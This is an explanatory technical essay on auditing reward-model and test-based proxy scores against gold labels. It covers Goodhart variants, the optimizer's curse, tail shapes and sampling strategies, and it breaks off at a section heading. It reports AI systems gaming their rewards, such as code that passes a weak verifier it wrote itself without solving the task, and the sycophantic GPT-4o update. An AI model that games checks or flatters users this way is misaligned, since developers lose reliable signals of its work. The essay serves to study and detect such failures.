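# Auditing the highest-scoring outputs of an optimized AI model: where proxy errors concentrate and how to sample them

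## What is the gap between a proxy score and a gold label, and why audit it?

AI models produce far more answers, computer code and legal opinions than people can check by hand, so developers score most outputs automatically. The score may come from a reward model (a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), an AI judge that grades against written instructions, or a suite of software tests. Each of these gives a proxy score, an easily obtained estimate of the quality the developers care about. A gold label is a trusted judgement of the same output that is harder to obtain, such as an expert's grade or a much fuller set of tests. Training and selection favour outputs with high proxy scores, and some outputs score highly only because of errors in the proxy. An audit uses a limited number of gold labels to find such outputs, estimate the average error, or repair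 the training.

### A chatbot, a reward model and a few experts

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions about tax. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company first trains a general language model to imitate good answers written by people. Then it shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. It uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number r, the proxy score. The fit usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The gold label is the grade a tax adviser gives the answer after looking up the law, which might take twenty minutes.

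At any point in training, the chatbot is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The company can use its reward model to get higher-scoring answers in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers to each question from the unchanged chatbot and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become.

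For code, the proxy score often comes from a quick test and the gold label from a stricter one. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these the weak and strong verifiers. In one of their two training environments, a model can write the test function that the weak verifier runs, so it can produce a hack, a program that passes without solving the problem. Their runs are small by industrial standards, but each still generates 10,240 outputs (256 per step for 40 steps). At twenty minutes each, the tax adviser would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to grade that many.

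### Putting both scores on one scale

The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold label, so it is positive when the proxy overstates quality. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes the average gap as g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), where Ĵ is the mean proxy score of the policy π and J is its mean true reward. Wahi warns that this value changes with the proxy's units and offset.

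The warning matters most for reward models because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons between answers only determine differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. A reward of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and subtracting an adviser's 7 out of 10 from it gives a meaningless number. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) addressed this by shifting each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, setting the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaling the proxies against held-out gold data. Because both averages start at zero, the average gap does too, and any average gap measured later is what optimization added. Wahi suggests reporting that difference, g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy, to separate it from error that was present from the start. A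 constant error does not harm selection, because a proxy that equals the true reward plus a fixed positive amount still ranks every output correctly, even though every gap is positive.

Proxy and gold scores look easier to compare when the labels are pass-or-fail, since both scores are then shares of outputs accepted. The baseline still matters, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) illustrates. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes from a programming benchmark. The benchmark's automatic tests accepted 34.9 percentage points more of the AI-written changes than the maintainers did. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had merged years before. When METR expressed both rates relative to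 the results for human-written changes, the gap shrank to about 24 points, which is still large. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, but about a third of the original gap came from strictness and noise in the maintainers' decisions, which served as the gold label.

The gap can also be negative. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests written to validate one specific change can be too strict as a general standard and reject valid solutions. METR also looked for this and found it in one of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests.

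### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy is quality plus noise, so picking high scores also picks favourable noise.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization moves outputs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds.
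- Causal Goodhart: someone acts on a feature that merely accompanies quality, and the score rises while quality stays put.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy for its own ends.

The same feature can cause more than one type of Goodhart failure. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may come to reward length itself. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative, which is a causal failure. If longer answers were better within the range people compared but stop being better at three pages, the failure is extremal. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy is inexact, even without a misleading feature like length. It is the reason to suspect the highest scores in particular, because favourable noise helped to produce them.

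### The 2022 experiment

Measuring the gap throughout training takes many gold labels, and for years the expense kept people from measuring it carefully. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided that expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of humans, to supply the gold scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimization progressed.

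"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, with a smaller decline for larger proxy models. For best-of-n, the gold score followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using n up to 1,000 and still held when tested with n up to 60,000. The paper attributes the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, links the α term to regressional Goodhart, and treats adversarial effects as unlikely in models as weak as those it tested.

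As the authors acknowledge, a gold reward model shows how far a proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. The tax adviser's grades have the same limitation, because a gold label is one that the auditor has decided to trust.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n up to 8,192. They found that the highest achievable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Buying more preference data therefore helps, but it is an expensive substitute for auditing.

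A rising proxy score can accompany better, unchanged or worse results on the real target, so the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats a downturn as something to measure rather than assume. Sometimes the downturn comes early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% (from 42 right answers to 28). The sample is small, but the direction is clear enough. The two scores come from different questions and use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not measure the gap.

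### What an audit is for

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. By OpenAI's account, the offline evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The testers had found a real error, but they could not offer an estimate of its size to weigh against the favourable statistics, and nobody had turned their impressions into a training signal.

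An audit can aim to find errors, estimate the average gap, or correct training. An audit meant to find errors succeeds if it finds many failures, or serious ones, per gold label, and the auditor can choose whichever outputs look suspicious. An audit meant to estimate the average gap needs an accurate estimate with a valid margin of error, which requires knowing how likely each output was to be chosen. An audit meant to correct training feeds its labels back into the model, as when Li and colleagues cut the reward of each hack that the strong verifier catches. In that case, a label is useful to the extent that it changes the next update, so labeling an output that hardly influences training is a waste even if it exposes a hack.

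Auditors commonly choose which outputs to check in one of three ways. A uniform audit gives every output the same chance of being checked. A top-score audit draws only or mainly from the upper tail, the small share of outputs with the highest proxy scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring examples with extreme reward during training. A disagreement audit scores each output with several reward models and checks the outputs whose scores differ most. It is related to an older idea from active learning, reviewed by Liu and colleagues, of asking people about the comparisons where the reward model is least certain.

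One sample probably can't do all three jobs well. A uniform audit is the straightforward choice for estimating an average, but when hacks are rare, nearly all the labels go to ordinary outputs. A top-score audit may find more hacks, but unless the auditor reweights the results, their average describes only the top-scoring outputs.

### The average gap of which outputs?

An average also requires a target population, which is the set of outputs it is taken over. The tax company could average over the answers from its starting model, the answers from its current policy, or the answers that best-of-n selects. The gap can be negligible in one of these populations and large in another.

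*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case in which the starting model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack with a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score. The reward still correlates positively with acceptability on the starting model's outputs. The paper goes on to reinforcement learning, but best-of-n is easier to work out by hand because it returns the hack whenever the hack is among the n draws.

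| Outputs audited | Share that are the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best-of-16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| Best-of-64 | 73% | 0.54 |

Acceptability rises and then falls, much as the gold score did in 2022. A uniform audit of 50 outputs from the starting model has about a 36% chance of missing the hack entirely, while the same audit after best-of-64 would almost certainly find it.

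A proxy can correlate with the true reward on the starting model's outputs and still fail once a model is optimized against it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as what happens when optimizing that score leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. Higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a better training reward either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an AI judge taken after 250 training steps worked better as a training reward than a later version that was more accurate on the static test.

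The populations overlap, which affects what "top-score" means. An answer's rank here is the fraction of the starting model's answers that have a lower proxy score. The chance that all n draws rank below u is uⁿ, so the highest-scoring draw has an average rank of n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n+1) is also the highest rate at which a best-of-n answer can beat a fresh answer from the starting model. With n = 16, the average selected answer is at the 94th percentile, and 81% of selected answers rank in the starting model's top tenth.

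Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. This shifts probability towards high scores. If the starting scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 0.5, the whole curve moves up by two standard deviations. Real training only approximates this. In this example, if the company labels 200 answers drawn uniformly from its trained chatbot, about half will score above a level that only 2% of the starting model's answers reached. A uniform audit of the optimized policy therefore already covers the starting model's upper tail, whereas 200 answers drawn from the starting model would include only about five that high.

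## Why should the gap be largest among the highest-scoring outputs?

Regressional Goodhart implies that the highest-scoring outputs score high partly because of errors in their favour. How much of their scores comes from error depends on how much quality and error vary across outputs, and it can be calculated exactly in a model where both follow bell curves.

### The normal model

The proxy score U is the sum of the true quality V and an error X, so U = V + X. For an auditor who trusts the gold label, V is that label and X is the proxy–gold gap. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same kind of sum, and Gao and colleagues prove the result below in an appendix.

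Consider all the outputs that score u. The best straight-line prediction of X from U has slope cov(X, U)/var(U). Because V and X are independent, cov(X, U) is simply var(X), while var(U) is var(V) + var(X). The expected gap is therefore

E[X | U = u] = u × var(X) / (var(V) + var(X))

and the rest of the score is expected quality. With normal variables the line is exact. Subtract the prediction from X, and the remainder is uncorrelated with U, which for jointly normal variables makes it independent of U. Its variance, var(V)var(X)/(var(V) + var(X)), is thus the same at every score. The average gap climbs steadily with the score, while individual gaps scatter around that average just as widely at the top as in the middle. Gao and colleagues also show that the formula for the average holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

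Errors lean upward among high scorers because, at a given high score, good outputs with a positive error outnumber excellent outputs with a negative one. Suppose quality has var(V) = 1 and error has var(X) = 0.25, and consider outputs that score 2. One might have quality 2.5 and an error of −0.5, and another might have quality 1.5 and an error of +0.5. The two errors are equally likely, but outputs of quality 1.5 are about seven times as common as outputs of quality 2.5. Outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 1.6, and the proxy overstates the quality of about four in five of them.

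This proxy is unbiased in the usual sense. For example, outputs whose quality is exactly 2 have an average score of 2. The gap appears only when someone sorts outputs by score instead of by quality, and best-of-n can sort only by score.

### A worked example

With the same variances, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.12 and a correlation of 0.89 with quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula that converts such figures into the accuracy that reward-model developers usually report, which is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Here the formula gives 85%. The expected gap is 0.2u, a fifth of the score.

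| Outputs | Average score | Average quality | Average gap | Share overstated by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Top 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 9% |
| Top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 | 19% |
| Best-of-100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Bottom 10% | −1.96 | −1.57 | −0.39 | 0.1% |

The figure for the top 10% is 1.755 × 1.12 × 0.2, where 1.755 is the average of the top tenth of a bell curve, in standard deviations above the centre. The highest of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the centre. The gap for best-of-100 is slightly smaller than for the top 1% because, in 37% of cases, none of the 100 draws reaches the top 1%.

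At every score, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.45. An answer from the tax chatbot that scores 3 has an expected gap of 0.6, but about one in eleven such answers is better than its score. With 100 gold labels at any single score, the average gap there could be estimated with a standard error of 0.045.

The score predicts the error only modestly, accounting for a fifth of its variance (0.05 out of 0.25). About 40% of the outputs that the proxy overrates by more than 1 are in the top tenth of scores, which is four times as many as if they were spread evenly. The other 60% have lower scores.

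Gao and colleagues give examples of best-of-n winners that show how much the gap can vary, even for a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The last two had similar proxy scores, but the gap was 1.23 for the tornado sentence and 0.40 for the pothole description. The curves in the paper are smooth only because they average over many questions.

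### Why low scores matter less

The same formula gives negative gaps for scores below zero. An output that scores −2 has an expected quality of −1.6, so the proxy understates it by 0.4. The gap in the first row of the table is zero because the proxy overstates the top half of outputs by 0.18 on average and understates the bottom half by the same amount.

That balance disappears once someone acts on the scores. Best-of-n discards low-scoring answers, and reinforcement learning makes them rarer. In the ideal solution with a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.5, the average score rises from 0 to 2.5, the average quality to 2.0 and the average gap to 0.5. Understated answers still hurt the company, which sometimes discards an answer better than the one it keeps. But customers never read the discarded answers, which no longer offset the overstated ones in the average.

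Selecting outputs only by score changes how many outputs have each score, but not what the outputs at a given score are like. In the normal model, the expected gap at a score of 3 is therefore 0.6 for the starting chatbot, the ideally trained chatbot and best-of-n. The company could learn about the trained chatbot's typical answers by labelling the starting chatbot's rare high scorers. However, real reinforcement learning can also discover kinds of answer that the starting model practically never gave, and then the two chatbots' outputs at the same score are no longer alike.

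### Older names for the same effect

Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. Students who get the highest scores on one exam tend to do a little worse on the next, because luck helped some of them the first time.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) looks at rankings instead of values. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people are not the best players. Agility and coordination matter too, and so few people are extremely tall that hardly any of them will also be extremely agile. The much larger group of very tall people contains more who are also exceptionally agile and coordinated. Similarly, the best of several thousand chatbot answers will often score a little below the top. The company does not know which answer that is, though, so the top-scoring answer is still its best guess, as Lewis says of charities and careers.

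Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name taken from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An executive who always picks the investment with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

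Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to win on merit. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) traced the original numbers to a faulty simulation. Expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 when they are two apart. In the normal model too, the fraction var(X)/(var(V) + var(X)) approaches 1 as var(V) falls towards zero, so if every answer to a tax question were equally good, the winner's whole lead would be error.

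Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an inflated estimate and that the decision may still be sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, likewise separates two quantities that people tend to confuse: how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, and how far the winner falls short of the best available option. For best-of-100 in the worked example, the overstatement is 0.56 and the shortfall is 0.26, since perfect selection would give an average quality of 2.51 and the proxy gives 2.24.

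### Why not simply shrink the scores?

Finding a gap that a formula predicts hardly requires an expert. In the worked example, multiplying every score by 0.8 turns a 3 into 2.4, which is exactly the average quality of the outputs that scored 3. The new score satisfies E[V | U] = U, meaning that outputs with a given score have that quality on average, so the expected gap is zero at every score, including the highest. Best-of-n still picks the same outputs, and the only change is that the company stops overestimating their quality. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this correction, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior distribution over true values and so pulls high estimates down.

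Shrinkage works well where people understand the noise. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves prompts and measures how much each variant helps. The true effects varied with a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while a typical measurement had a standard error of 3.05. A variant measured with that error should keep only about 28% of its lead over the average. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time. They compared scores on a small test set with accuracy on held-out questions. With 16 test questions, the winners' average measured advantage differed from its held-out value by 5.0 points. Shrinkage cut the difference to 0.6 points.

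Sometimes shrinkage improves the choice as well as the estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but dice rolls have distorted their labels, which read anywhere from 36 to 60. Taking the box marked 60 yields 45 coins. Pulling the unreliable labels towards their average shows that the box marked 50 is the better choice. A tax company whose reward model is much noisier on inheritance law than on payroll could gain in the same way by shrinking the inheritance scores more.

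The objection to auditing the top becomes even stronger once the company has a few labels. Suppose it draws 200 outputs uniformly from its starting chatbot, labels them, and fits a line that predicts the gap from the score. In the normal model, this estimates the slope as 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.03. The predicted gap at a score of 3 is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.09, although hardly any of the 200 outputs scored that high. If the normal model is right, the company would learn little more by labelling the top scorers.

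### Only labels from the tail can test the correction

Hu and Tang could estimate their noise from the test results, because the scatter across individual questions shows how unreliable an average over 16 questions is. The company can't estimate its reward model's error by repeating the measurement, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time. The scores have a variance of 1.25, which fits var(V) = 1 and var(X) = 0.25, with a factor of 0.8, and fits var(V) = 0.25 and var(X) = 1, with a factor of 0.2, equally well. The company needs gold labels to tell which is correct.

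A company also needs a factor that fits the set it selects from. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help anyone choose among answers to one prompt. Landesberg's figures imply that a line fitted to all the answers would keep roughly 80% of any difference in score, but only about 40% of a difference between two answers to the same prompt is real. A company that applied the 80% factor to its best-of-n winners would still overstate their quality.

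The harder problem is that the straight line may not hold at the highest scores. Of 200 outputs drawn uniformly from the starting chatbot, only about two fall in the top 1%, so the company fits the line mostly to ordinary outputs and extends it to scores where it has almost no evidence. If errors have heavier tails than a bell curve, or depend on quality, the extension can be badly wrong. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that under some heavy-tailed errors, the expected quality of extremely high-scoring outputs falls all the way back to the overall average. In a mild form of this problem, Hu and Tang's normal-distribution model predicted too much real improvement where the true effects were heavy-tailed. Its average prediction error was 0.064, compared with 0.034 for a version that used the observed distribution.

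A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about its highest-scoring outputs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model has a very low average error on past data but is biased in a region where past data are rare. An optimizer that searches for the highest prediction ends up in that region.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. The usual proof assumes that the prior is correct, which no one can guarantee. Demski puts more trust in calibration, the requirement that nobody could systematically improve the estimates by raising or lowering them according to their size. This is the same condition, E[V | U] = U, treated as something to check against outcomes. Someone who has seen many high estimates turn out too high can correct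 the next one, but there is no such record for extreme values that have rarely come up. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in an AI safety research programme, adds that optimization usually moves towards actions about which the designers have little data. If the prior is mistaken, the corrected score is itself an imperfect proxy, and maximizing it recreates the original problem. Mudd and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on priors in online experiments and proposed reducing it with shrinkage that adapts to each experiment.

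The best reason to label the top scorers is therefore to test the correction. After shrinkage, the normal model predicts that gaps in the top 1% will average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Labeling fifty of these outputs would estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.06. If their scores overstated quality by an average of 1.0, rather than the 0.6 that the correction removes, the remaining gap of 0.4 would be about six standard errors from zero. The uniform sample has only two outputs in the top 1%, too few to show this gap because the standard error of their average would be about 0.3.

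### Does this deserve the name Goodhart?

In the normal model, stronger selection always helps. Best-of-100 gives an average quality of 2.24, best-of-1,000 would give more, and the expected quality of an output rises by 0.8 for each additional point of score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues on this ground that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, because the measure was already imperfect and making it a target does not make it worse at the upper end. The post proposes reserving the term for losses beyond the error that any imperfect measure entails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) takes the law to predict that optimizing the proxy past some critical point lowers true performance. By that definition, the normal model never exhibits Goodhart's law.

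Manheim and Garrabrant use a broader definition, in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse, and they call the regressional form the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. In the worked example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 over all outputs, but 0.64 within the top tenth and 0.53 within the top hundredth, because the scores there differ so little while the scatter in quality at a given score does not change. The proxy is therefore worse at ranking the best outputs against one another, even though its slope is the same. The critical post mentions this effect of a restricted range but expresses doubt that Manheim and Garrabrant had it in mind.

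Hu and Tang describe a case that meets even the stricter definition through noise alone. Suppose every proposed change to a system is slightly and equally harmful, and the system adopts the best-scoring proposal whenever it appears to beat the current version. Noise will sometimes make a harmful change look like an improvement, so performance drifts downward even though each adopted change appears to be a gain. Testing more candidates at a time makes this happen more often. The harm arises because the rule compares proposals with noisy scores to a current version that is better than all of them. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it draws all its candidates from one pool. Shrinkage would also avoid it, because it would pull every proposal's estimated effect back to the harmful average, and the system would reject them all.

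The dispute over the word matters in practice because the normal model rules out a decline in gold score under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues use this to argue that the decline they saw must have had some other cause. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. When the standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly dropped as best-of-n selection grew stronger, but when it was a model trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold score declined for nearly every proxy, which independent normal errors cannot produce.

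## How does the shape of the errors change that prediction?

If the gold score falls as best-of-n selection grows stronger, either the errors do not follow a bell curve or they depend on quality. In both cases the gap can still be large among the highest scorers, and is often larger than the normal model predicts. The prediction changes more for the quality of those outputs, which may be excellent, ordinary or worse than a random draw.

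### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. With a bell curve, they become rare faster and faster, and fewer than 1% of errors beyond four standard deviations also exceed five. With a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, 24% of the errors beyond any number of standard deviations also exceed the next. With a heavy tail, that share rises towards 100% as errors get larger. In Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, 53% of errors beyond four standard deviations exceed five, and 73% of those beyond nine exceed ten.

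*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, which means its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Strictly, no reward model has heavy-tailed scores, because a finite set of possible inputs has a highest score. The paper still uses the term for models whose scores get large enough and fit a heavy-tailed curve over the range they cover.

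Tails matter because a high score can come from quality, error or both. If both have light tails, a high score most likely comes from a mixture, since two moderately rare values are more probable than one extreme value. If the errors have a heavy tail, it most likely comes from one extreme error. The worked example shows this effect when the errors follow a Student's t distribution, with quality still normal with variance 1 and the error variance still 0.25. The correlation between score and quality remains 0.89.

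| Score | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Scores above 6 are also much more common when errors are heavy-tailed, occurring in about one output in 7,000, compared with one in 25 million when errors are normal.

### What happens as selection gets harder

Kwa and colleagues prove that the trend in each column of the table continues as the score threshold t rises. Both results assume that the error X is independent of quality. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, so that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) falls to zero, and quality has a finite average and no upper limit, then the average quality of outputs scoring above t grows without limit. If the errors are instead subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is thinner than the tail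 of error by more than a factor of t, then the average quality of the top scorers returns to the average of all outputs. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart because selection loses all its benefit, though the selected outputs are no worse than random ones.

This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. An output of quality v scores above t if its error exceeds t − v. When t is very large, an error above t − 2 is hardly more likely than an error above t, so an ordinary output is almost as likely to score above t as a good one. Most of the proof shows that outputs good enough to reach t through quality alone are too rare to affect the result.

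A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t. As t grows, the average score still rises by at least c, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. For example, suppose the starting scores follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and a new policy gives answers scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand replies. Its average score rises by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.013. If the starting scores followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same divergence would raise the average by at most 0.28.

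A uniform audit of 200 answers from such a policy has an 82% chance of missing all the extreme ones, whereas sorting the answers by score would expose them immediately. The paper presents this policy as one of several possible results of training and describes reward and divergence rising together as more likely.

### A more accurate proxy can do worse

The reassuring theorem for light tails assumes that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues show how easily it fails without that assumption. If quality and error are independent and normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, expected quality is a fifth of the score, and harder selection keeps helping. Removing the error from every output whose quality is below −1 or above 1, about a third of them, makes the proxy more accurate and leaves it unbiased at every level of quality.

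It is also much worse to select on. An excellent output now scores highly only because it is excellent, while a mediocre output can still score highly through a large lucky error, and such errors are far more common than excellent outputs. Average quality is about 0.88 among outputs that score 2 but only 0.29 among those that score 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit at extreme scores as zero. It should be 1, because normal errors still favour the best of the mediocre outputs, but the counterexample holds with either value, since quality no longer grows without bound.

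They add that independence seems to fail in practice. They found light tails in the open reward models they measured, so they think dependence between error and quality is the more likely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

### Average quality at each rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start without any assumption about errors. They define Q(u) as the average gold quality of answers at rank u, where rank is again the share of possible answers with a lower proxy score. Because all n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), and

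average quality of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The formula contains ranks and gold labels but no proxy scores, so an auditor can check whether selection works without putting proxy and gold scores on one scale. The formula also shows that the relevant region is narrow, since 47% of winners come from the top 1% of ranks when n = 64.

The same reasoning gives the value of one more draw. The new answer matters only if it outranks the best so far, and then it changes the result by the difference in Q between the two ranks. The average change is ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u), which gives the most weight to changes in Q near u = n/(n + 1). The effect of going from 100 draws to 101 therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

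If Q never falls, extra draws never lower average quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the quality of best-of-n also has at most one peak. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q. So if a company's gold score declines under best-of-n, average quality must fall somewhere along the ranking, and the company can find where by labeling enough outputs in the right part of it.

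### Three limits

To explain why Q might fall, Gui and colleagues again treat the score as quality plus independent error, and they assume that quality has a maximum. Suppose half of the tax chatbot's answers are right (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). A right answer needs an error of s − 1 to score s, and a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the density of the errors, the odds that an answer scoring s is right are p(s − 1)/p(s). The table gives the share of right answers for three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

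| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |

The general result depends on λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls at extreme values. Each additional unit of error divides the density by about e^λ. At extreme scores, the share of outputs with quality r is proportional to their original share times e^(λr).

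- For normal errors λ grows without limit, so only the highest quality survives and Q rises to the maximum.
- For Laplace errors λ is constant, and Q levels off between the average and the maximum.
- For heavy-tailed errors λ falls to zero, the original shares come back, and Q returns to the average of all outputs, which statisticians call the prior mean.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already proved the plateau and the return to the average for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also found that, with power-law errors, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Poor outputs need larger errors to pass a high threshold, and in a power law, larger errors tend to overshoot it by more, so the very highest scores belong disproportionately to poor outputs. Their calculations suggest that with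 a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can already be counterproductive. In the normal model with nearly the same correlation, quality keeps improving at best-of-100 and beyond, so an auditor can infer very little about safe selection from the correlation without also knowing the tail of the error distribution.

A higher correlation delays the decline in quality but does not prevent it. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors (Student's t with 2.5 degrees of freedom), Gui and colleagues found that quality peaked at n = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at n = 32 when it was 0.95, with a smaller drop afterward at the higher correlation. When the errors had lighter tails, such as Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, quality had not declined by n = 512, although in theory it eventually must.

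Even in the favourable case of normal errors and evenly spread quality, the shortfall from maximum quality shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√(log n). Halving it means raising n to the fourth power, so a company using best-of-100 would need about 100 million draws.

### Why normal errors can make selection worse than chance

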